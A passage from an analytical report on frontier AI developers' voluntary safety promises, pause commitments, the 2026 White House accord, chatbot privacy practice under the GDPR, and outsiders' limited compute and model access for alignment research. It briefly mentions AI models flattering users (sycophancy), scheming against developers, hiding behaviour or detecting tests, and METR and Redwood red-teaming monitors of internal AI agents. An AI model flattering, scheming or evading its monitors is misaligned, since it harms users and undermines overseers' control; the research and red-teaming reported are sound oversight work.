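Some of the best evidence in the Index comes from the companies' own answers, since they have little reason to invent unflattering ones. OpenAI reported that outside experts finished their safety tests only after it had deployed the models widely within the company. It also said it had no written policy requiring it to tell any outside body if it found that a model posed an unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" relevant information with governments in such a case. Telling a regulator about a dangerous model takes very little effort compared with the harm it might prevent, so the lack of a firm duty to do so is more informative than a low grade.

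The survey also covered how far companies had put their safety frameworks into practice. These frameworks set out the dangers a developer will test for and how it will respond. OpenAI said that implementation was in progress, Anthropic and Meta that their frameworks were substantially in place, and Google DeepMind that its framework was fully in place. Z.ai hadn't published one. Several companies published fuller frameworks as deadlines under European and American law approached, so even this progress isn't purely voluntary.

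### Promises to stop

The most expensive promise a developer can make is to stop building more capable models until it can make them safe. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Institute's reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts and thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

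In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web noted in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The change has drawn particular criticism because the company has presented itself as unusually careful. The Institute traces it to version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safeguards to its models' abilities, and recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

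A serious argument for dropping such a promise is that a developer that pauses alone gives up its lead to competitors that may be less careful. In Gan's model, described earlier, restraint by one company reduces the danger far less than a common rule would. The argument against dropping it is that a promise conditional on competitors' behaviour fails in a close race, which is when people need it.

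Both arguments support the claim that voluntary promises don't last under competitive pressure. If a lone pause is pointless, it makes little sense for a company to keep its promise unless a rule or agreement also covers its rivals. If a lone pause would help, four companies have given up a useful safeguard. Either way, the companies were free to rewrite the promise before it became hard to keep, so they didn't need to break it.

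The changes are much weaker evidence that safety work itself has declined, since a company can do more research each year while becoming less willing to stop because of the results. The reviewers who criticised Anthropic for its retreat also praised it for a comparatively detailed framework, commitments to third-party audits and solid tests for models that scheme against their developers.

By summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But the proposals would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. The companies haven't said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

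Their record on military work is more mixed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once prohibited military uses of their models, but all four dropped those prohibitions between 2024 and 2026 and began seeking defence partnerships. Anthropic kept two narrower limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its model, Anthropic refused and lost the contract. NDTV reports that the Pentagon also banned the company over their disagreement about AI safety. A company can therefore keep a voluntary promise even when it loses business by doing so, though Anthropic had already given up a broader one.

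### Restraint that no law required

On November 30, 2026, Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Sceptics of voluntary safety would not have predicted such a delay. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

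Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model internally, out of customers' view, for research into making AI more capable.

These steps are direct evidence against the claim that companies always sacrifice safety under pressure. Anthropic took them while preparing to sell shares to the public, when a delay could easily have worried investors. But it also had a reputation to repair, because twelve days earlier the Center for AI Safety had organised a public statement, whose signatories included several eminent scientists, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The delay may have come from conviction, public pressure or both.

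The delay probably has little effect on overall risk. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of its length. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and the delay doesn't bind any other developer. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could be wrong by a lot, but even a postponement ten times longer would be less than five weeks.

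A delay can do more than postpone danger. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a security flaw that would have let someone steal the model, the benefit doesn't depend on how fast the industry moves. Outsiders can't yet tell how much the delay will achieve, and Anthropic alone decides when its filters are good enough to resume releases.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed a broader form of restraint. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want developers to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

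Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's results on this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that limiting it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model through trial and error after pretraining and can make it more capable without making it correspondingly better at predicting text. A developer could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

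OpenAI's proposal shows that a leading developer sees a reason for common limits, but it is not yet evidence of restraint because OpenAI hasn't given anything up. Kaplan's response shows how much technical work companies would have to do before they could agree on a limit. They would also have to comply with the competition law described earlier.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, sacrificed some of the capability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. For an open-weight model, removing dangerous knowledge is more useful than adding a filter, because anyone who downloads the model can switch a filter off.

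Moonshot's decision is a good example of voluntary public-interest safety work because the company accepted a worse test result to protect people who aren't its customers. The commercial cost may have been modest, since most customers don't buy a model for its ability to attack computers. The safety benefit was also limited. The precaution roughly doubled the number of test tasks the model failed, but the model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored only 33%.

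### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed earlier voluntary commitments that leading developers made to the Biden administration in July 2023. These included internal and external security testing and work on ways to detect AI-generated content. After the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments under the next president. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

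By then the companies had made progress on security testing and on protecting themselves from cyberattacks and disloyal insiders, according to an MIT Technology Review assessment described by FedScoop. They had done less to report their systems' abilities publicly and to give outsiders ways to report problems. They had made the most progress on several measures that also protect the companies themselves, and FedScoop notes that it isn't clear whether they acted only because of the pledge.

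The 2026 accord is a single page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which explains how the accord's four layers (internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee) should work. The controls have to track models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are supposed to stop models from hacking into other systems. The board committee receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find.

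Because the controls apply during training, they could address accidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. The board committee is useful because a safety team that can report to the board has some protection from a manager who wants to release a product quickly. Reporting to the board might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team when managers refused its requests for chips.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop the standards the accord leaves open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also fails to define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm to examine a narrow set of risks, or to assess controls the firm had helped design, and still say it had complied. Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter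 requirements, but financial auditors already have independence rules to prevent the same kind of conflict.

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced dates for putting the accord into practice. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31. They are also to announce a process for introducing the internal controls by that date. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

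Because the accord contains no penalties, a company that misses a deadline can keep training and releasing models. Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Existing consumer protection law might apply if a company falsely told customers it had complied, but the accord adds nothing to that law.

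A company that ignored the accord could still face criticism from the White House, questions from business customers about why it had no auditor, and a Congress more willing to legislate. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. These pressures work best when others can see the failure. Anyone can find out whether a company has announced an auditor, but the auditor's reports go to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them.

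The accord may lead to more safety work, especially at companies that had no external auditor or board committee, but it provides less assurance that the work will continue when it becomes expensive. Hiring an auditor by December 31 costs a frontier developer very little compared with its revenue. A harder test will come when an auditor reports a serious fault in a model the company is about to release, just after a competitor has released its own.

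## Privacy before and after legal duties

Privacy is a useful comparison for alignment because developers handle personal data both with and without a strict legal duty to protect it. In the European Union, a 1995 directive restricted what companies could do with such data, and a stricter regulation replaced it in 2018. The United States has no general federal privacy law. Privacy also conflicts with revenue more directly than much alignment work does. An AI agent that stops making unauthorised purchases is easier to sell, but a developer that never reuses its customers' conversations gives up training material and, increasingly, advertising income.

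### What a conversation is worth

Developers have already gathered most of the English text they can find on the web, so chats are one of the few large sources of new human writing. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, calls them "very valuable" in Kantrowitz (2026), *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot’s Privacy Settings*. One reason she gives is that models can deteriorate if developers keep retraining them on AI-generated text.

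Companies can also make money from chats through advertising. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so that is less than a dollar a year per user, though subscribers to the more expensive plans don't see ads. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* reports that OpenAI's target is $2.5 billion, which gives the company a reason to make better use of what it knows about each person.

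OpenAI can choose advertisements based on a person's current conversation, past chats and the advertisements they have clicked on or hidden, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. Advertisers don't see the chats. But they can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers for OpenAI to match with its users, according to The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей*, which summarises an investigation by the news site 404 Media. An advertiser can target the people on a list only if it has more than 25,000 matches.

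The conflict may be partly technical. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that the most accurate models have to memorise much of their training data, so strong privacy guarantees make them less accurate. One such guarantee is differential privacy, under which the result of a calculation barely changes if any one person's data is left out.

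Suppose a company publishes the average salary of 1,000 employees, who each earn between $0 and $200,000. One person can change the average by up to $200, so the company has to add random error of roughly that size to hide whether any one person was included. A large model learns billions of numbers instead of one, and people's writing varies widely, so hiding one person's data requires far more error. This argument relies on proofs about simpler statistical problems and applies to strong privacy guarantees. Removing names and phone numbers from chats reduces accuracy much less, but it protects people less.

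### What developers do by default

Users can't see what happens to a chat after they send it, so they depend on what the developer discloses. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 28 policies and related documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They classified the contents using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second researcher checked each classification. Most of the documents dated from May 2025.

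All six companies appeared to train their models on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, the evidence was a notice in its chatbot, since its written policies didn't discuss AI training. Only Microsoft described removing particular personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. To understand OpenAI's practices, the researchers had to read six documents. The study compares what companies disclose, so a developer that protects data without mentioning it would look worse than it is.

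Anthropic was the exception until shortly before the study appeared. It trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed, but in August 2025 it changed its terms to allow this unless they refused. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company keeps new or resumed chats for five years if a user allows training and for 30 days otherwise.

Anthropic told existing users about the change in a pop-up and required them to choose before continuing to use Claude. That is better than changing a policy quietly, but the default matters because many people accept whatever a company has already selected. Anthropic said the data would improve its models' abilities and its systems for detecting harmful use, so the change wasn't purely commercial.

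By 2026, most of the main chatbots had similar defaults for personal accounts. The table below combines Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* with newer information from Microsoft:

| Chatbot | Trains on personal chats by default | Can US users refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes | Yes |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | Yes | Yes |
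| Meta AI | Yes | No |
| Copilot (Microsoft), updated app | No | Not needed |

Refusing to have one's chats used for training usually affects only future training. If a human reviewer has read a chat, Google can keep it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history. Meta has used conversations with its chatbot to target advertisements since December 2025, and Americans can't decline this.

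Competition hasn't pushed every developer towards weaker privacy. Microsoft moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic. Its older Copilot app trained on chats unless users opted out. In the version released on August 18, 2026, Microsoft doesn't use personal users' prompts, responses or files to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its products. Microsoft didn't give a reason in its announcement, but the data may have become less important to it because Copilot sits alongside its paid office software.

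A published privacy policy is somewhat stronger than the voluntary safety commitments described earlier, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own policy. A company can still rewrite the policy for data it collects later, but the Commission has long insisted that the old promises apply to data the company already holds unless users agree to the change.

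### Better terms for business customers

Businesses get much stronger protection from the same companies. ChatGPT's training setting is off by default for Enterprise, Business and Education accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Anthropic's 2025 change excluded customers on its commercial terms, including developers who build products on Claude. King and colleagues found that companies across the industry typically exempted business data from training.

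Paying isn't enough to get these terms, since OpenAI also trains by default on the chats of individual Plus and Pro subscribers. A large business has more bargaining power because it can have a lawyer read the contract and can move thousands of users to another provider. Some of its demand for privacy, like its demand for safety, comes from its own legal duties.

The difference between business and consumer terms shows that developers can run a successful service without training on every conversation. But giving consumers the same terms as businesses could deprive developers of training data, because consumers' chats may supply what businesses withhold.

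### What European law changed

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. One basis is consent. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without consent if its reason is good enough and doesn't override the person's rights. People in the European Union can object to some uses, and regulators can impose large fines.

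ChatGPT's advertising allows an unusually direct comparison because OpenAI sells the same product under both systems. In the United States, the company can draw on a free user's wider activity unless they switch personalisation off. In the EU, it has to ask first, as Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* explains. European users who decline still see advertisements based on their current chat and rough location.

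The advertisements also arrived later in Europe, where OpenAI introduced them in 31 markets in August 2026, six months after the American launch. Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark* attributes the delay to the GDPR, but businesses often launch at home first, so the law may not explain all of it.

The law's protection has limits. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI relies on legitimate interest, not consent, for advertisements based on the current chat. A European who asks for help choosing a mattress may therefore see a mattress advertisement without having consented to it. Clara Westbrook, a privacy lawyer quoted by Digiday, thinks users could feel pressured to pay for a plan without advertising. OpenAI's policy also mentions a free version without advertisements, but its usefulness will depend on the additional restrictions that come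 with it.

OpenAI probably asked for consent from the start because of what had happened to Meta. Meta first argued that personalised advertising was part of its contract with users, and regulators fined it €390 million in January 2023. It then claimed a legitimate interest. After the EU's highest court ruled on the issue, regulators rejected that argument too, and Meta turned to consent. By then, the GDPR had been in force for more than five years.

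The law has had less effect on training. *Bescherm je privacy bij AI* (October 2026), a guide from the Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond, tells readers how to turn training off in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so Dutch users have to opt out much as Americans do. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, accepted that legitimate interest could justify training an AI model in some circumstances. Meta's users in the EU and UK gained more from the law, since they can object to training through a form that Americans don't have.

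### Effects on tracking, data and competition

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor analytics. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%.

Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so supplier concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew. Across all categories combined, both the cuts in suppliers and the rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising, the category regulators scrutinised most. This suggests that companies respond to the prospect of enforcement as well as to the text of a law.

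*The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) uses data from a company that tracked visitors to online travel sites. Under the GDPR, the company could observe 12.5% fewer consumers. The remaining consumers were easier to follow over time and more valuable to advertisers. A likely explanation is that people who used to delete their cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors, could now refuse tracking altogether. Before the law, each deletion had made the same person look like a new visitor.

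Other companies cut back on data as well. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) compared European and American customers of a large cloud computing provider. They estimated that the GDPR led European firms to store 26% less data and do 15% less computing than similar American firms, and that it raised the cost of using data by 20% on average. The earlier directive and voluntary privacy promises had not produced these large changes in ordinary business practice.

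Some of the burden fell on new products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. These counts give an abandoned app the same weight as a popular one, but the fall in new apps is a serious warning about how hard compliance can be for small developers.

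### What regulators made AI developers do

European regulators have also used the GDPR against AI developers. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a form for Europeans who objected to training. In April, it also gave users worldwide a way to keep new chats out of training. The timing suggests that Italy's pressure may have helped people elsewhere, although OpenAI could have been planning the setting already.

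In 2024 Ireland's regulator took X to court over the training of Grok, and X agreed not to use public posts it had collected from Europeans over about three months. At the regulator's request, Meta postponed its plans to train on Europeans' public posts. It went ahead about a year later, with better notices and an easier objection form.

These interventions produced delays, clearer information and ways to refuse. They didn't stop developers from training on personal data, and they mostly left people to protect themselves by finding a setting or filling in a form. The GDPR is therefore evidence that a binding rule can change what companies do, but the change may be much smaller than the law's supporters hoped.

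### When safety work uses private conversations

Stronger privacy can make some safety work harder. In September 2026, Cox revealed in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help OpenAI improve its models. OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to summarise what users wanted and rate several possible answers from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. One aim was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree with users. Several lawsuits allege that sycophancy in an earlier model contributed to suicides.

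This is valuable alignment work, and real conversations probably reveal sycophancy better than invented ones. But the contractors also received summaries of users' past chats, which sometimes included the users' locations. OpenAI first removes details such as names and email addresses, though it admits its filter can miss unusual identifying information. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep their conversations secret.

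The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic also has people review chats to improve its models, but only if users have left the training setting on. Asking clearly for permission would reduce the conflict, but it could make the sample less representative, because people discussing a mental health crisis may be especially likely to refuse.

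Consent works less well for detecting misuse, since a criminal would decline. Opting out of training therefore doesn't prevent every review, as Business Today's *Can people at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft read your AI chats?* notes. Microsoft explains in its guidance for the older Copilot app that users can't opt out of human review when it suspects a violation of its rules. Microsoft also lets outside research organisations examine chat logs to learn how people look for extremist material.

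Monitoring affects many innocent people even if the detector is very accurate. Suppose one chat in 100,000 involves planning a serious crime, and a detector catches 99% of those chats while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Out of a billion chats, it would correctly flag 9,900 and wrongly flag about a million. If people reviewed every flagged chat, about 99% of the chats they read would be innocent.

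A better misuse detector would intrude less on users' privacy, but training it may require more real conversations. Anthropic gave this as one reason for its 2025 data policy change, saying the data would make its systems less likely to flag harmless chats. The same chats could also help improve Claude's coding, and users have to accept both uses or refuse both. A law could require separate choices, or let developers keep data for detecting misuse but forbid them to use it for advertising.

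### How far the lesson applies to alignment

Privacy law works partly because regulators can check many of its requirements. An official in Madrid can open a ChatGPT account and see whether OpenAI asks before personalising advertisements. A regulator would need access to a company's systems to find out whether it deletes chats after 30 days, but the question has a definite answer.

Alignment is harder to regulate in this way because researchers still lack reliable tests of whether a model is safe. Lawmakers can more easily require specific actions, such as running particular tests, admitting outside evaluators, keeping records and reporting incidents. A regulator could check that a developer had done all of these, but the developer could still release a dangerous model. Privacy law has a milder version of this problem when users click "agree" on notices they haven't read.

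The evidence from the GDPR therefore gives more reason to think that companies will respond to rules than that regulators can make AI safe. It also suggests that an alignment rule would need continuing enforcement, since the fall in websites' use of outside suppliers lasted only where regulators paid most attention. Enforcement would also have to be much faster than it was against Meta. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a five-year dispute about one model's safety would end long after the developer had replaced it.

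## Who has the compute, model access and knowledge for alignment research

Enforcing a rule about alignment would require people who can examine a model independently. They need computing power, access to the model's inner workings, knowledge of how the developer trained it, and experience. These make up safety capability, the means to find and fix dangerous behaviour in advanced models, and frontier developers have far more of it than anyone else. If outsiders can't check a company's alignment work, a government has to trust the company's account or require it to open its work to inspection.

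### Computing power

A researcher with one or two chips can question a small model and study how it arrives at its answers. With a few more, she can fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on new examples, for example to test how easily its safeguards can be removed. Experiments on pretraining need much more compute. To test whether removing certain documents from the training data makes a model less deceptive, she has to train one model with the documents and one without, and preferably repeat both runs to check whether the difference was due to chance.

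*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, for days at a time. Most (85%) had no budget for renting chips from cloud companies. More than half used GPUs to analyse models, but only 17% pretrained any, all with fewer than a billion parameters. The survey spread by word of mouth and social media in April 2024, so its percentages are rough and may be out of date.

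Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long pretraining would take on such equipment. Four A100s, data-centre GPUs that cost about $19,000 each, could train a model with a billion parameters in 18 days and one with 6.9 billion in 170 days. Comparing two sets of training data, with three runs of each, would therefore take 108 days with the smaller model and almost three years with the larger one. Both models are tiny by frontier standards, and their results may not hold for large models.

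Some researchers have access to far more GPUs than others. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 62% of the language researchers who reported their resources had fewer than eight GPUs, while 6.6% had about 86% of all the GPUs in the survey. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) reports that a shared university or regional cluster typically has a few hundred data-centre GPUs. Some academics use company clusters of up to tens of thousands of GPUs, but they get access through internships and joint projects, so they can use these clusters only for research that a company wants.

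The largest developers have far more computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a standard Nvidia data-centre chip, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI has about 10–15% of the world's working AI chips, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably have under half.

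Most of the world's AI chips are outside the frontier developers' control and run such things as advertising systems and other companies' models. Universities could rent some of them if they had the money, though the hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026. Their access could also get worse if the frontier developers' share grows. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, expand a third faster than the total, and have about 80% within five years.

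*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that in 2024 companies produced almost 90% of the models that Epoch AI classed as notable, and universities produced none.

### A university budget and a frontier training run

*Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, speculates that Anthropic trained its Claude Mythos model with about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the true figure, but 10²⁷ is reasonable to use as an example.

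An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so the training run would take

10²⁷ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 5 × 10¹¹ seconds

on one chip, or about 140 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, roughly what large customers paid in 2024, the bill would be $280 million. The real cost would be higher, because chips never run at full speed for a whole training run and the developer also pays for staff and failed experiments.

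Allen and Taufer compared spending on computing research at 146 of America's most research-intensive universities. The median was $6.1 million a year in states that belong to a federal programme for building research capacity, and $14.9 million in other states. The training run would cost as much as a typical university spends on computing research in 46 years in the first group, or 19 years in the second. Khandelwal and colleagues' typical respondent had four A100s, which would take more than 25,000 years to complete the run.

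This comparison exaggerates the disadvantage for alignment, because most alignment experiments don't involve training a frontier model from scratch. A fairer comparison is with a safety team inside a company, and even a neglected team can have more computing power than a wealthy country's academics. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got only 1–2% of the company's computing power, but 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would be about 17,000 H100s. Khandelwal and colleagues found that Switzerland was planning 10,000 for all its universities together.

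### Access to models

More chips wouldn't help a researcher who can't access the model she wants to study. Most outsiders reach the best models through a chat window or an API, which lets their software send text to the model and receive its answers. This is enough to test behaviour, such as whether a model flatters users or gives dangerous instructions.

Other experiments require the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training. With the weights, a researcher can fine-tune the model to see whether a hidden unwanted behaviour returns. The researcher can also read the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while working on an answer, for signs that it has detected a test or represents its own statement as false. Strauss and colleagues point out that API access often leaves out the internal details that matter for safety.

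Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, rate what someone needs in order to use each of the main methods of controlling a model's behaviour. They made the ratings to show who could misuse the methods, but the same requirements apply to anyone who wants to study them at full scale:

| Method | Access | Computing power | Expertise | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the pretraining data | The whole pretraining process | Very high | High | Fundamental |
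| Training after pretraining, such as human feedback | The weights | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Persistent |
| Controls on the running system, such as hidden instructions and filters | The running system | Negligible to moderate | Low to moderate | Superficial |

The methods that change a model most deeply are the hardest for outsiders to study. An academic can cheaply test whether a filter blocks a question about explosives, but only a few companies can directly test whether a frontier model would be safer if it had been trained without text about explosives.

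Outsiders also can't see a company's unreleased models, which can considerably change how fast progress appears to be. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old speed, but Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

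### What developers keep to themselves

Developers have published many of their alignment methods, including training on human feedback and training a model to criticise its own answers against written principles. They are much more secretive about the materials they work with. According to Strauss and colleagues, only the companies hold the logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data and algorithms they use for fine-tuning, and the results of many internal tests.

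These materials determine much of what a published method does. Two companies could both train on human feedback, but one might tell its raters to reward confident answers and the other to reward admissions of doubt. Ball and Hackemann stress that the developer chooses the raters, briefs them and decides which comparisons to use. An outsider who has read the paper on the method but not the raters' instructions doesn't know what the company was training the model to do.

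The clearest recent case of secrecy concerns how fast Anthropic is improving its models. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had access to scores for unreleased models, figures on training and staffing, and internal surveys and documents, and it held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and some subjects were off limits in the interviews.

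METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Under the terms of access, Anthropic could remove anything from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to state that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

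Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR had identified. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

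The safety argument for the cuts is serious, because publication might intensify the race described earlier if a competitor could copy whatever had doubled Anthropic's speed. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't judge which reason mattered more because they can't see what the company removed.

A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused and repeated the company's reasons (White, 2026, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but arguing that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence (Byrne, 2026, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He asked for a copy by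 December 11.

Byrne's distinction is sound, because a rival can't copy a method that only a few legislators have read unless one of them leaks it. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger against publication than against confidential inspection by a public body. The risk of a leak is a reason to set conditions on that inspection.

The case is limited as evidence about alignment because Anthropic's cuts concerned how it makes models more capable, and they don't show that it is hiding a safety technique. Anthropic also let METR in voluntarily. With a more secretive developer, there would have been no report and so no controversy. Outside reviews don't always end this way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies' redactions hid nothing important to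 its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identifies.

### Experienced staff

Much of what researchers know about training large models is never published. They learn it from failed runs, colleagues and internal tools. METR relied heavily on two Anthropic employees, who spent a good deal of time collecting data and discussing the analysis. METR believed these two researchers knew the most about measuring AI's effect on the company's research. Without their help, outsiders given the same files would probably have misunderstood some of them.

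*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that universities may also lack the engineers who make large experiments work. In a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 41% of the academics who responded said their institution's cluster couldn't combine GPUs from several machines for one job. Professors also spend time on grant applications, budgets and compliance, work that a company would give to other staff.

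A few skilled people can still learn a great deal about a company's safeguards if the company gives them access. For this kind of work, access matters more than large amounts of compute. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its internal AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A single METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, also in three weeks.

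Outside organisations can also raise large sums. METR received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is enough to hire experienced researchers, but less than OpenAI spent on cloud computing every two days, on average, in 2025.

### How the inequality could concentrate safety capability

Critics of the present arrangement fear that advantages in compute, model access and knowledge reinforce each other until only a few companies can tell whether advanced AI is safe. This argument rests partly on evidence and partly on inference.

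In some cases, outsiders without privileged access have been unable to check important claims. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of automated research. METR (2026) reviewed it and concluded that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR reached this judgment using unpublished material, including the survey's questions, an internal review, some monitoring results, and five passages missing from the public version (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

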